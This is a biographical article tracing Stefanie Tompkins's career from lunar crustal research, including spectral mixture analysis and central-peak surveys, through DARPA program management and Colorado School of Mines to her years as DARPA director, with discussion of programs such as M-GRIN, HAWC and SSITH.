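# Stefanie Tompkins: from lunar geology to director of DARPA

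## Training as a lunar geologist: Brown and SAIC

Stefanie Tompkins is an American geologist who directed the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) from March 2021 to January 2025. DARPA, founded in 1958, is a small agency of the US Department of Defense that funds outside teams to develop breakthrough technology for national security. Tompkins (2012), in *Ensured Operations in the Commons*, told a defense-industry conference that the agency's purpose is to prevent and to create "strategic surprise", which means protecting the United States from unexpected technology and developing technology that its rivals don't expect. *Rapid Research* (Brook, 2021), a profile in Brown University's alumni magazine, credits the agency with contributions to the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft. Tompkins worked at DARPA for a decade before becoming its director. She started as a program manager,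 an official hired for a few years to conceive a research program, select its teams and manage the work.

Her career in outline:

- 1987: bachelor's degree in geology and geophysics, Princeton University
- 1987–1991: military intelligence officer, US Army
- 1993 and 1997: master's degree and doctorate in geology, Brown University
- 1993–1996: associate scientist, SETS Technology, Hawaii
- 1996–2007: Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), rising from senior scientist to assistant vice-president
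- June 2007–January 2018: DARPA, rising from program manager to acting deputy director
- February 2018–March 2021: vice president for research and technology transfer, Colorado School of Mines
- March 2021–January 2025: director of DARPA
- From May 2025: provost, Colorado School of Mines

GovConWire's *DARPA Director Stefanie Tompkins to Serve as a Keynote Speaker* (2022) gives the months of Tompkins's first period at DARPA. She led a platoon in South Korea while serving in the Army, according to Brook.

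Tompkins received her master's degree from Brown in 1993, according to *Alumni Impact* in the university's research magazine, Impact: Research at Brown, and to its alumni magazine. By 1992 she was already first author of a conference abstract on a lunar crater, with her future doctoral adviser among the co-authors. She must therefore have gone to Brown in 1991 or 1992, soon after leaving the Army. Some summaries of her life incorrectly put her there from 1993 to 1997.

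### Deep rock at the surface

Tompkins's adviser was Carle Pieters, who studies the Moon's minerals through the light they reflect. In her 1997 dissertation, *Central peaks of impact craters as probes of lunar crustal composition*, Tompkins used laboratory and remote spectra to work out what the Moon's crust is made of below the surface.

The answer matters because it tests the leading account of how the crust formed. In that account, described in *Compositional Variations in the Vicinity of the Lunar Crust-Mantle Interface* by Martinot, Flahaut and colleagues, the young Moon had an ocean of molten rock. As it cooled, olivine and pyroxene, which are *mafic* (rich in iron and magnesium), crystallized first and sank. Plagioclase, a lighter mineral, crystallized later and floated, forming a crust of anorthosite, a rock that is more than 90% plagioclase. In 1977 the geologists Ryder and Wood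 proposed that the crust becomes more mafic with depth. They inferred this from rock melted by two giant impacts, which was more mafic than the Moon's surface.

Nobody has drilled deep into the Moon, but impacts can bring deeply buried rock to the surface. In craters wider than about 10 to 20 km, this rock rebounds after the impact and forms a central peak, according to *Lunar Crater Identification in Digital Images* (2020). The wider the crater, the deeper the source of the peak. Cahill, Lucey and Wieczorek (2009), in *Compositional variations of the lunar crust*, use a rule that puts the source at least $0.109\,D^{1.08}$ km deep for a crater $D$ km wide, which gives about 6 km for a 40 km crater and about 30 km for a 180 km crater. Peaks in craters of different sizes therefore sample different depths, somewhat like drill cores, though each sample comes from a different place and its depth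 is an estimate.

Geologists can then identify the rock from the light it reflects. Pieters, Tompkins and colleagues (1997), in *Mineralogy of the mafic anomaly in the South Pole-Aitken Basin*, describe the spectral features of the main minerals. Iron in pyroxene absorbs light near 1 and 2 micrometers, which produces two dips in the spectrum. The first dip lies at about 0.93 to 0.95 micrometers in pyroxene with little calcium and closer to 1.00 in calcium-rich pyroxene. Olivine has its dip just beyond 1 micrometer. Plagioclase is bright and has only a broad dip near 1.25 micrometers. Long exposure in space darkens lunar soil and weakens the dips, so freshly exposed rock gives the clearest spectra.

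The method has a bias that comes up again in the later disputes. As little as 2% pyroxene or olivine by volume can completely hide the plagioclase dip, as Martinot and colleagues note, so the absence of the dip is weak evidence that plagioclase is missing.

### Unmixing a pixel

Tompkins's most technical contribution as a student was to spectral mixture analysis, a method used in imaging spectroscopy, which measures reflected light at many wavelengths for every point of an image. Each pixel in an orbital image blends the light from everything in a patch of ground, often 100 meters across or more. Spectral mixture analysis is one way to separate that blend into its components.

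The method treats the spectrum of a pixel as a weighted sum of a few *end-members*, each of them the spectrum of one pure component:

$$R_b = \sum_i f_i\, r_{ib} + E_b, \qquad \sum_i f_i = 1$$

Here $R_b$ is the reflectance of the pixel in wavelength band $b$, and $r_{ib}$ is the reflectance of end-member $i$ in the same band. The fraction $f_i$ is the share of the pixel that end-member $i$ accounts for, and $E_b$ is the error left over. The second equation requires the shares to add up to one.

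An analyst usually begins by choosing end-members from the image itself, looking for pixels that seem close to pure and refining the choice by trial and error. A least-squares calculation then finds the end-member fractions for each pixel that leave the smallest errors across all the bands, producing one map per end-member. Finally, the analyst can match the end-members to a library of reference spectra to learn which materials they represent.

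An invented example with one band and two end-members shows how this can go wrong. The bright end-member has a reflectance of 0.60 and the dark one 0.20. For a pixel with a reflectance of 0.30, the bright fraction $f$ must satisfy $0.60f + 0.20(1-f) = 0.30$, so $f = 0.25$ and the dark fraction is 0.75. But a pixel with a reflectance of 0.15 gives $f = -0.05/0.40 = -0.125$, or minus 12.5% bright material and 112.5% dark. The pixel is darker than the dark end-member, so that end-member cannot have been pure.

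This happens all the time with real images, because the analyst can only choose from pixels that exist, and on a natural surface perhaps none of them is pure. In *Objective Determination of Image End-Members in Spectral Mixture Analysis of AVIRIS Data*, Tompkins, Mustard and colleagues point out that no choice of image end-members gets rid of every impossible fraction. (AVIRIS is an airborne imaging spectrometer.) They treated the end-member spectra $r_{ib}$ as unknowns, along with the fractions $f_i$, instead of fixing the spectra in advance.

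That makes the problem harder. The equation now multiplies one unknown by another, so a single linear calculation no longer solves it. Tompkins and her co-authors used damped least squares, an iterative technique that Tarantola and Valette had published in 1982. The analyst supplies a starting model, consisting of plausible end-member spectra and rough fractions, and says how far the solution may stray from it. Each round then improves on the last:

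$$m_{j+1} = m_j + \left[G_j^T C_{nn}^{-1} G_j + C_{mm}^{-1}\right]^{-1}\left[G_j^T C_{nn}^{-1}\big(d - g(m_j)\big) - C_{mm}^{-1}(m_j - m_0)\right]$$

The list $m_j$ holds the current guesses for the unknowns, and $m_0$ holds the starting model. The measured reflectances are $d$, while $g(m_j)$ are the reflectances that the current guesses would produce. $G_j$ records how much each predicted reflectance would shift if each guess changed slightly. The covariance matrices, $C_{nn}$ for the data and $C_{mm}$ for the model, express how much the analyst trusts each. In the last bracket, the first term moves the guesses toward fitting the data, and the second damps that movement by pulling them back toward the starting model. The calculation repeats until the error falls below a set threshold.

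The resulting end-members may match no pixel in the image, and the co-authors call them "virtual". In the invented example, a virtual dark end-member of 0.10 repairs the impossible pixel, whose bright fraction becomes $(0.15-0.10)/(0.60-0.10) = 0.10$. But it also raises the first pixel's bright fraction, which was already sensible, from 0.25 to 0.40. A virtual end-member of 0.05 would have removed the negative number just as well, and only the starting model and the damping favor 0.10. "Objective" in the paper's title is thus a little strong, because the procedure still depends on the analyst's judgment, though that judgment is now written down as numbers that somebody else can check and rerun. Tompkins (1997), in *Optimization of Endmembers for Spectral Mixture Analysis*, the full journal account with co-authors, makes the more modest case that the procedure is repeatable and can supplement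 existing methods.

The co-authors first tested the method on artificial data, for which they knew the exact end-members and fractions. It recovered the true spectra from a variety of starting models, as long as they kept the constraints loose. They also varied the number of end-members. With too few, the solution could not meet the constraints. As they added more, the error fell steadily up to the correct number and hardly fell after that, so an analyst can use this pattern to tell how many components a scene contains.

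Next they tried small parts of an eight-band image of Bullialdus, a lunar crater that Pieters had studied earlier. The results broadly matched those of the traditional method, but with much lower error, and fractions very rarely fell below zero or rose above 100%. This is weaker evidence than the artificial test, because a model that can adjust its end-members as well as its fractions will nearly always fit better, and nobody knew the true answer for Bullialdus. The journal version added a natural scene on Earth.

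### The crust in 109 craters

In 1994 the Clementine spacecraft spent 71 days in lunar orbit and took just under two million images, as Nozette, Rustan and colleagues reported. The images provided data for a survey of the whole Moon. In *Mineralogy of the lunar crust*, Tompkins and Pieters (1999) used them to examine the central peaks of 109 craters between 40 and 180 km wide. They believed the rock in these peaks had come from 5 to 30 km below the surface.

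They selected distinct areas within each peak, took a five-color spectrum of each area and classified it by two main measures. The "key ratio" indicates the amount of mafic minerals, and "spectral curvature" describes the shape of the absorption dip, which distinguishes low-calcium pyroxene from high-calcium pyroxene and olivine. From these measures they estimated mineral abundances, matched them to known types of highland rock and mapped the result. They inferred depth partly from each crater's location. A crater in the highlands brings up rock from the upper crust, while a crater inside an old impact basin, where the upper crust is thin or gone, reaches the lower crust.

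Later researchers disagree about what the survey found. Cahill and colleagues write that it "yielded no clear vertical or lateral patterns in lithology", while Martinot and colleagues cite it as showing an increase in mafic minerals with depth. The original abstract confirms the second reading. In it, Tompkins and Pieters describe a crust that goes from pure anorthosite near the surface to "more mafic, low-Ca pyroxene-rich compositions with depth". They put its overall plagioclase content at about 81%, more than most researchers then assumed. The first reading probably comes from their other main result, that rock types varied within single groups of peaks, at scales of 100 meters, and varied more in the lower crust than in the highlands.

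In *The composition and origin of the lunar crust*, Wieczorek and Zuber compared central-peak compositions with a two-layer model of the crust that they had derived from geophysical data. The two agreed well, with 88% plagioclase in the upper crust and 65% in the most mafic part of the lower crust. This supported the 1999 trend with depth, but the check was hardly independent, since it used Tompkins and Pieters's mineral data. By the same model, only 17 of the 109 craters had reached the lower crust.

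Cahill and colleagues made new measurements of 55 peaks at eight wavelengths, extending into the near-infrared, and compared each spectrum with those computed for thousands of mineral mixtures. The peaks dominated by mafic minerals came from the lower crust, mainly in two unusual regions of the Moon. In the highlands, though, plagioclase-rich rock came from every depth, including close to the mantle, which they concluded does not fit a steady increase in mafic minerals with depth. They also found a more mafic crust overall than Tompkins and Pieters had. But they had chosen about half their craters because models put the source of the peaks in or near the mantle, so this comparison is weak evidence about the crust as a whole.

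The most direct challenge came from Lemelin, Lucey and colleagues (2015), in *Lunar central peak mineralogy and iron content using the Kaguya Multiband Imager*. They used nine-band images from a Japanese orbiter and new maps of crustal thickness from GRAIL, a NASA mission that measured the Moon's gravity. In 34 central peaks they found no increase in mafic minerals, either with depth below the surface or with closeness to the mantle. The average peak had much the same composition as the surface. Thirty-four peaks is a small sample compared with 109, but the estimates of composition and depth were better. GRAIL had also greatly lowered estimates of the crust's thickness. Models from the Clementine era put it at 60 km on the near side and 68 km on the far side, while the GRAIL averages were 34 to 43 km for the whole Moon. The estimated origin of a peak from 25 km down could therefore change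 from the middle of the crust to near its base without any new data on its minerals.

Two surveys with the Moon Mineralogy Mapper, an imaging spectrometer with 85 channels, have since supported part of the 1999 claim. In 2018 Martinot and colleagues studied 36 craters whose peaks or inner rings should come from near the boundary between crust and mantle. They found plagioclase widely even there, which is evidence against a simple layered crust. But the pyroxene changed from high-calcium to low-calcium with depth. Martinot, Flahaut and colleagues (2020), in *Mineralogical survey of the anorthositic Feldspathic Highlands Terrane crust*, found hints of the same change in 75 highland craters. Tompkins and Pieters's claim that low-calcium pyroxene becomes more prominent among the mafic minerals with depth has held up better than their claim that mafic minerals increase with depth.

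### The floor of the largest basin

In their 1997 paper, Pieters and three colleagues used central peaks for a narrower purpose, to study the South Pole–Aitken basin on the far side. The basin is about 2,500 km across and more than 8 km deep, and an impact of that size might have dug through the crust into the mantle. They examined a strip of Clementine images running from outside the basin to its center, together with twelve central peaks from Tompkins's survey. Nearly everywhere inside the basin they found norite-like rock, a mixture of plagioclase and low-calcium pyroxene, and no sign of the olivine they would have expected from the mantle. They concluded that the basin floor consists mainly of lower crust, perhaps melted and mixed by the impact. They acknowledged that five-color data could not exclude olivine in a mixture with up to an equal amount of pyroxene.

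Better instruments later showed that the rock was not uniform. In 2013 Brown University reported that the researcher Moriarty had used the Moon Mineralogy Mapper to compare the central peaks of four craters in the basin and found substantial differences, with some peaks richer in magnesium than others. The origin of the rock is still disputed. In a 2017 simulation by Melosh and co-workers, which Martinot and colleagues discuss, the impact reaches the upper mantle. On that view, the low-calcium pyroxene is itself a mantle mineral, and the absence of olivine does not rule out a mantle origin.

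China's Chang'e-6 mission brought back soil from the Moon's South Pole–Aitken basin. *KREEP-Bearing Noritic Lower Crust Under Apollo Basin* (2026) describes two glass beads in that soil, formed by impacts, with the composition of norite. Their chemistry suggests that they came from the inner ring of Apollo, a smaller basin inside South Pole–Aitken, and the researchers interpret them as lower crust. This matches what Pieters, Tompkins and their colleagues had proposed for the region, but the evidence is only two beads, and their place of origin is inferred.

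### From scientist to manager

A footnote to the 1997 paper gives Tompkins's new address as Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large US government contractor, in Chantilly, Virginia. She had joined SAIC in 1996, a year before she finished her doctorate, and was working there when the 1999 survey of craters appeared. It was her second industry job. From 1993 to 1996 she had been an associate scientist at SETS Technology in Mililani, Hawaii. This was evidently the small business that Colorado School of Mines' *Mines Vice President Stefanie Tompkins named DARPA director* mentions as her start in the private sector.

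Tompkins stayed at SAIC for ten years. According to NSI's *Dr. Stefanie Tompkins* (2022), an official biography, she conducted and managed research in planetary mapping, geology and imaging spectroscopy, and rose from senior scientist to assistant vice-president and line manager. The biography doesn't name individual projects, so her published papers are the best evidence of her work in this period. NASA funded some of her lunar research, and she was a principal investigator for the agency. She also served on the science team of the Moon Mineralogy Mapper, whose data were later used in several tests of her work. The instrument flew on India's Chandrayaan-1 orbiter in 2008 and 2009, after she had moved to DARPA.

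Tompkins has since described geology as good preparation for judging other people's research. She told Brook that it was "a wonderful springboard" for looking across disciplines, and in Impact: Research at Brown she said that a geologist has to draw on mathematics, chemistry, physics and engineering. Her own papers support this to some extent, since the work on end-members is applied mathematics and the crater survey required both mineral physics and the mechanics of impacts.

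## Program manager, office director and university research head, 2007–2021

Tompkins left SAIC for DARPA in June 2007 and became a program manager in the Strategic Technology Office. DARPA's program managers work in several technical offices, and DARPA (2021) describes this one as "systems-oriented".

### How a DARPA program is made

DARPA usually hires program managers for three to five years. A manager can first test an idea through small exploratory contracts, which the agency calls seedlings. If the idea still looks promising, the manager proposes a full program with technical goals, a schedule and a budget. The manager's office director has to back the proposal, and the director of DARPA has to approve it.

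According to DARPA, the agency then looks for teams, often through a public call for proposals known as a Broad Agency Announcement. Inside GNSS's *DARPA Seeks PNT Robustness, Flexibility with All Source Positioning and Navigation Program* (2012) describes one example from Tompkins's office, the 2012 call for the second phase of a navigation program. The office asked for hardware designs, real-time algorithms and new kinds of measurement. It scheduled a June 19 briefing for possible bidders and wanted full proposals by August 10.

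Most programs run in phases, and between phases DARPA can drop a team or give it more money. A program that works still needs a transition, in which a military service or a company takes over the result and develops it for use. Managers leave after a few years, so they often don't see how their programs end.

### Navigation without GPS

NSI's official biography credits Tompkins with creating and managing programs in "ubiquitous GPS-free navigation" and optical component manufacturing, but does not name the programs. Colorado School of Mines' *Stefanie Tompkins named VP for research and tech transfer* (2017) adds solar energy and body armor, also without program names.

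GPS signals don't reach underground or underwater, and an enemy can jam them. The usual backup is inertial navigation, which starts from a known position and tracks every acceleration and turn after that. Small measurement errors accumulate, and Physics Today's *DARPA looks beyond GPS for positioning, navigating, and timing* (2014) put the drift of a standard instrument at about 1.8 km per hour.

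DARPA had several programs on this problem while Tompkins was a manager. Precision Inertial Navigation Systems (PINS) aimed to reduce the drift by measuring motion with a cloud of laser-cooled atoms. The physicist Mark Kasevich told Physics Today that his company had demonstrated sensors good enough for a drift of 5 meters per hour, which would be 360 times better. He also said he had thought the technology was "5 years away for the last 10 years". Robust Surface Navigation worked out a position from radio signals that people transmit for other purposes, with a few added beacons. These signals are stronger than those from GPS satellites, so they can reach a soldier inside a large building. Sub-Surface Navigation used low-frequency beacons underground.

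It is uncertain which of these programs Tompkins created. She did not create PINS. DARPA's *Precision Inertial Navigation Systems (PINS) Workshop* (2003) shows that the Defense Sciences Office had already announced a workshop that year to form research teams for it, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *The future of precision-guided munitions* names Jay Lowell, an Air Force officer, as its manager. Robust Surface Navigation is a better match for the biography. According to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011), the agency spent $5.2 million on it in fiscal year 2010, began building a prototype and planned to pass the technology to the Army and US Special Operations Command. The document doesn't list program managers.

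All Source Positioning and Navigation, the program behind the 2012 call, also fits the dates of her tenure. It aimed to build a system that could accept any mix of sensors without months of retuning. Inside GNSS reported that the first phase convinced DARPA this was achievable. By 2014 another manager, Lin Haas, was speaking for the program.

### Lenses that bend light on the inside

*M-GRIN Aims to Simplify Specialized Optics* (2011), a trade-press report, quotes Tompkins as the DARPA program manager explaining Manufacturable Gradient Index Optics (M-GRIN). She argued that over the previous century every part of an optical system had become smaller and lighter except the optics.

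A conventional lens consists of uniform material, so light bends only where it enters and leaves. The designer can choose the material and the shapes of the two surfaces, and correcting the remaining blur and color errors usually takes more lenses, which add weight. In a gradient-index (GRIN) lens, the refractive index, a measure of how much the material slows light, changes from place to place. Light therefore bends inside the lens too, and even a flat disk can focus it. In the most common design, the index falls with distance $r$ from the central axis:

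$$n(r) = n_0\left(1 - \frac{A r^2}{2}\right)$$

Here $n_0$ is the index on the axis and $A$ is a constant that sets how steeply the index falls. Light passing through the center of a thin disk of thickness $t$ lags behind light at distance $r$ by an optical path of $n_0 A t r^2/2$. An ordinary thin lens of focal length $f$ produces a lag of $r^2/2f$, so the disk acts as a lens with $f = 1/(n_0 A t)$. If $a$ is the disk's radius and $\Delta n$ is the difference in index between center and edge, this becomes

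$$f = \frac{a^2}{2\,t\,\Delta n}$$

A hypothetical disk 10 mm in radius and 5 mm thick, with an index difference of 0.08, has a focal length of $100/(2 \times 5 \times 0.08) = 125$ mm. Large GRIN lenses are demanding even in theory, because a disk twice as wide needs four times the index difference, or four times the thickness, to focus at the same distance.

Making them was even harder. Teichman, Holzer and colleagues describe the traditional method in detail in *Gradient Index Optics at DARPA* (2013). A glass rod is soaked in molten salt until ions from the salt have replaced some of those in the glass. The soaking time grows with the square of the radius, so a rod ten times as wide takes a hundred times as long. Milojkovic, Tompkins and Athale say in a November 2013 journal editorial, *Gradient Index Optics*, that in practice this had limited manufacture to lenses 2 to 3 mm across.

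M-GRIN aimed to turn such lenses into a product. DARPA's *Manufacturable Gradient Index Optics* describes the goal as a system that could make anything from a single lens to thousands. DARPA (2010) told prospective teams that the technology was at readiness level 3, roughly a laboratory proof of concept. The formal first phase began in September 2010, although Teichman and colleagues date the program from 2008. Its two test problems were solar concentrators and lightweight night-vision goggles. The solar work may be why the university listed solar energy among Tompkins's fields.

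Four main teams took part, led by the University of Rochester, Tompkins's former employer SAIC, Surmet and Northrop Grumman. SAIC's team used a method from an earlier DARPA program, begun in 2002, on lenses modeled on animal eyes. A machine presses two molten plastics into a layered sheet, then repeatedly slices the sheet, spreads the pieces and stacks them, doubling the number of layers each time. Eleven rounds give 4,096 layers. Once the layers are much thinner than a wavelength of light, the film is transparent and its refractive index is the average of the two plastics' indices, weighted by volume. For example, a film made of equal parts of plastics with indices of 1.49 and 1.57 has an index of 1.53. Workers then stack 70 to 100 films with different indices, fuse them under heat and pressure, mold the block into a curve and polish it.

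The Rochester team achieved the clearest measured result, cutting the soaking time from a year to less than four weeks by changing the glass, the temperature and the salt bath. DARPA judged this process mature enough to stop funding it after the first phase.

Much of the other work was factory troubleshooting. At one point SAIC's films suddenly lost optical quality, and the team found that its supplier had changed the raw plastic without notice. The average length of the molecules was the same as before, but the lengths varied more. The team was too small a customer to influence the supplier. Measurement was also a problem, because checking the surface of a GRIN lens doesn't show whether the inside is right. Rochester built a test that sends a laser through the material and records how far the beam bends.

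The program had planned to reach low-rate production by September 2013 but evidently missed that date, since two months later Teichman and colleagues listed a proof of principle for molding and cutting accurate lenses among the remaining tasks. They also reported a "surprising disappointment" that every team had struggled to show a significant advantage over conventional lenses in a real application, although some people had expected uses to appear as soon as the lenses could be manufactured. DARPA formed a government design team to look for such an application. Heat and humidity were another obstacle, because both can change the shape and optical properties of the plastic lenses.

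Teichman and his co-authors worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses. DARPA had paid the institute to write the history, and the institute had also developed measuring techniques for M-GRIN. They therefore had little reason to exaggerate the program's failures, which makes this part of their account credible. Overall, they judged that the program had significantly advanced the field and made niche products possible. The editorial that Tompkins co-wrote in the same month was more upbeat. It expressed hope that the new work would "bring lenses out of the 19th century and into the 21st" and didn't mention the difficulty of finding applications.

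By then somebody else was running M-GRIN. Tompkins was a program manager until 2012, and DARPA's *Manufacturable Gradient Index Optics (M-GRIN) Phase 2* (2012), a contract award notice, dates from March of that year. She can take credit for getting the program through its first phase, but she also shares responsibility for a plan that put manufacturing first and left working out who needed the lenses until late.

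### From running programs to choosing them

Tompkins next served as deputy director of the Strategic Technology Office until October 2013. According to the biography accompanying the editorial, she led program managers working on communications, intelligence, surveillance and related fields. A deputy helps the office director decide which ideas to fund and whether existing programs are on track. She then became DARPA's chief of staff, coordinating work across the agency for its director. The chief of staff has little direct authority over research but sees the work of every office.

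In 2014 she became director of the Defense Sciences Office. This was her first chance to shape a whole portfolio, because an office director recruits program managers and decides which of their proposals go to the head of the agency. DARPA describes the office as "highly exploratory", and Colorado School of Mines lists atomic physics, biochemistry and materials science among its fields.

Some of the office's programs were close to her earlier work on navigation. GPS receivers find their position by timing radio signals, so a timing error of a billionth of a second becomes a distance error of about 30 cm. The office's Quantum-Assisted Sensing and Readout program aimed to make the best laboratory clocks portable. DARPA's *Beyond GPS* (2014) reported that its researchers had built clocks that would be off by less than a second in 5 billion years. A companion program used very short laser pulses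 to synchronize such clocks over long distances. Both programs were already under way by July 2014, so their early results are weak evidence of Tompkins's judgment as director.

EXTREME, a program in new optical materials, started while she was in charge. DARPA announced it in August 2016, with Predrag Milojkovic, her co-author on the 2013 editorial, as program manager. It explored finely structured surfaces and materials that can control light in ways ordinary lenses and mirrors cannot, whereas M-GRIN had varied the refractive index inside a lens. The aim was to shrink a military optical system to the size of a sugar cube.

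In 2018, according to DARPA (2021), the agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency began adapting ideas from EXTREME for cameras on drones, with work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Naval Research Laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories. This transition passed the work from one research organization to others, but did not put equipment into use. Approving EXTREME was partly Tompkins's decision as office director, but Milojkovic, his successors and their teams did the technical work.

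Tompkins became acting deputy director of DARPA in January 2017, after the director, Arati Prabhakar, left and the deputy, Steven Walker, moved up to replace her. The deputy, the agency's second-highest official, helps the director run it, including its budget and choice of programs, and takes over in the director's absence. Tompkins held the job for a year but did not become the permanent deputy. On January 8, 2018, Walker gave the permanent post to Peter Highnam, the research director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, as Leadership Connect reported. Mines had already announced Tompkins's next job.

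### Research head at Colorado School of Mines

In February 2018 Tompkins became vice president for research and technology transfer at Colorado School of Mines, a public university that specializes in engineering and applied science. She oversaw all of its research and represented it to outside partners. Technology transfer means getting university discoveries into commercial or public use.

Her job was now to help researchers find funding rather than to award it. When Mines announced her appointment, she said that a decade in research funding had taught her how people decide where to invest, and that she wanted to build "new bridges" between the university's researchers and sources of money. She planned to meet every faculty member as an early step, and was glad to return to a place "where geology is a big deal".

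How well she did at the Colorado School of Mines is difficult to judge. When she left in March 2021, the university's president, Paul Johnson, said in a press release about her promotion that Mines had expanded "the scope, scale and impact of its research" under her and built solid partnerships with industry, government and other universities. The release gave no figures for research income, patents or new companies to support this praise. The university had been more specific about her time at SAIC, crediting her with a plan that quadrupled the research revenues of one science and technology center.

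Tompkins said the job had prepared her for national problems such as the supply of critical minerals, the raw materials that industry and the military need and might have trouble obtaining, "about which I knew little when I first arrived". She was a geologist, but her own research had been on the crust of the Moon. She also said she now understood much better the part universities play in national security research, and looked forward to working with those that had DARPA contracts.

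## Directing DARPA, 2021–2025, and leaving it

DARPA went through directors quickly in the year before Tompkins returned. Steven Walker left in January 2020, and his deputy, Peter Highnam, was acting director until Victoria Coleman took over in September. Coleman left on January 20, 2021, the day of Joe Biden's inauguration, and Highnam became acting director again. Air & Space Forces Magazine called this turnover fairly unusual for an agency whose directors typically stay for at least a few years.

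The news site Defense One had reported on January 19 that the Biden team had picked Tompkins, though the choice was still "pre-decisional". The post doesn't require Senate confirmation. She took office on March 15 as the 23rd director, according to DARPA, and Highnam stayed on as her deputy. She was the fourth woman to run the agency, and all four have served since 2009. Inside Defense described her as one of Biden's first political appointees in the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate. She started before Biden had named the under secretary who oversees DARPA.

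### Nearly one new program a week

When news of Tompkins's selection broke, DARPA had about 200 employees and a portfolio worth $3.5 billion. Colorado School of Mines later described the agency under her as a "$4 billion-plus organization". *JUST IN*, a trade-press report by Magnuson, gives the figures she presented at a conference in August 2022: 90 to 100 program managers, about 1,800 projects and about 50 new initiatives a year. That works out at roughly 19 projects per manager and about $2 million a year per project.

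Tompkins approved 40 to 50 new programs a year, nearly one a week, which was too many for anyone to study the technical details of them all. The six technical offices do most of the screening, and the director mainly influences the conditions in which other people choose.

In *On Point*, an interview with the military electronics association AFCEA that evidently dates from late 2023, Tompkins said her highest priority was "ensuring DARPA stays DARPA". She feared it might become a "top-down, overly structured organization", and thought the director had to protect its program managers' freedom. She told Brook that her new, more administrative role was a form of "giving back" to the next generation of managers. She said a program was ready for approval when its proposers had achieved "crispness" in their vision of what they wanted to do for the world.

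Her other stated aim was speed.

### The case for failing

Tompkins used one argument to defend both speed and failure. People who try to make every decision perfect "start to slow down", she told Brook, a trap she thought had caught many other organizations. In a 2016 report quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, she said much the same about careers. The longer people stay in one place, the more averse to risk they become, and they refine what they are doing when they should throw it out and start fresh. By this reasoning, an agency that wanted fewer failures would have to study its ideas for longer and would end up with safer ones.

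In *Accelerating Innovation for the Warfighter*, her written statement to a Senate subcommittee on April 6, 2022, Tompkins argued that no other defense agency works on projects with such a high chance of revolutionary results "or such a high possibility of failure". Before describing DARPA's current programs, she warned the senators that "some of these may fail". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) had already described a culture of risk-taking and tolerance for failure at DARPA.

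Some programs can be useful even if the technology disappoints. Quantum Benchmarking, which began in 2021, aimed to develop tests of what quantum computers could do and to estimate how large a machine each use would need. Tompkins told the senators that such computers might have little value beyond breaking codes. If the program established that, it would have succeeded, and could save the government a lot of money. That argument is harder to make for programs meant to build something, such as a missile, than for research meant to answer a question.

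Outsiders cannot easily tell a bold choice from a bad one, because both can end in a failed program. Counting successes helps if there are enough programs. Suppose that 20% of programs succeed under good judgment and 10% under poor judgment. Of 45 programs started in one year, about nine would succeed under good judgment and four or five under poor judgment, a gap that luck could easily hide. Of 180 programs started over four years, the numbers would be about 36 and 18, a gap that luck would seldom produce. However, success has to be defined the same way throughout, and many results come in after the director has left.

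The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to do this kind of counting before Tompkins became director. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO wanted to know how many had led to something the military used, which is called a transition. It concluded that DARPA had some success, but defined and assessed transitions too inconsistently for GAO to report a reliable rate.

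GAO then took a random sample of ten programs and looked for what had helped. The two most important factors were demand from the military or industry and a link to a field in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were generally visible when a program started. Ten programs can't establish much about the whole portfolio, but the finding is consistent with the trouble Tompkins's own lens program, M-GRIN, had finding applications.

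The auditors also criticized DARPA's leaders for leaving transition to the program managers, giving them little training in it and not regularly checking their plans during program reviews. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) summarized the danger as the "valley of death", in which a new technology stalls because buyers want it more mature than researchers are prepared to make it. GAO recommended regular checks of transition plans, more training and wider sharing of technical data from finished programs.

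The Defense Department rejected most of this. It replied that the director already discussed transition at a program's first briefing and at later milestones, that a dedicated office helped managers and recorded the outcomes, and that training suited to each program was better than a general requirement. It also refused to make DARPA put more data into public repositories. In June 2018 a DARPA representative told GAO that the agency planned no further action, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented. The department's argument about training is partly convincing, since managers stay for only a few years. Its reply doesn't answer the complaint about counting, because an office can record every outcome and still use inconsistent definitions.

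Tompkins therefore inherited an agency that had declined to change how it assessed transitions. But it was putting more effort into commercializing research through its Embedded Entrepreneurship Initiative, which gives a research team an average of $250,000 to hire an experienced business executive for one to two years, along with mentors and introductions to investors. In early 2021, around the time she arrived, DARPA began expanding the initiative to 150 technologies. She told the Senate that over two years it had helped more than 50 teams raise over $275 million and start a dozen companies. The figures are encouraging, but DARPA presumably picked promising teams, and some of them would have found investors anyway.

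### A missile and a processor

Two programs from her Senate statement show how different the evidence for a DARPA success can be.

The Hypersonic Air-breathing Weapon Concept (HAWC) was a joint effort with the Air Force to build a missile that flies at more than five times the speed of sound. Its engine, a scramjet, burns fuel in air that rushes through it at supersonic speed, so, unlike a rocket, the missile doesn't have to carry its own oxygen. In 2021 an aircraft released a HAWC missile, and the scramjet started seconds later.

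The military wants such a weapon for its speed. At 1.5 km per second, about five times the speed of sound at high altitude, a missile covers 1,000 km in 11 minutes. A subsonic missile flying at 250 meters per second takes 67 minutes. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, the faster missile also has 36 times as much energy per kilogram. This is why Tompkins could say that HAWC would do significant damage even without explosives.

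The test showed that the missile could separate from an aircraft and start its engine, which is difficult. Tompkins did not tell the senators how fast, how far or how accurately it flew. She said the flight brought HAWC "one step closer" to becoming a program of record, which a military service formally adopts and pays for, so in April 2022 it had not yet become one. Her own share in the result was small, because a missile takes years to design and build, and DARPA must have decided to fund this one before she became director.

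The second program, System Security Integration Through Hardware and firmware (SSITH), dealt with computer security. Attackers often use software to exploit weaknesses in a computer's processor. The usual remedy is to patch the software each time, which Tompkins called "patch-and-pray". SSITH's researchers designed processors that would block whole classes of these attacks in the hardware.

To test the designs, DARPA held its first bug bounty, a contest in which outsiders look for security flaws. Its engineers built an online platform that gave hundreds of security researchers remote access to the experimental processors. Tompkins told the Senate that the work had "proven" robust protection against known classes of hardware weakness. That claim is too strong, since failed attacks don't rule out a successful one, and she didn't say how many flaws the participants had found. The contest was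 still a much tougher test than a demonstration by the designs' inventors.

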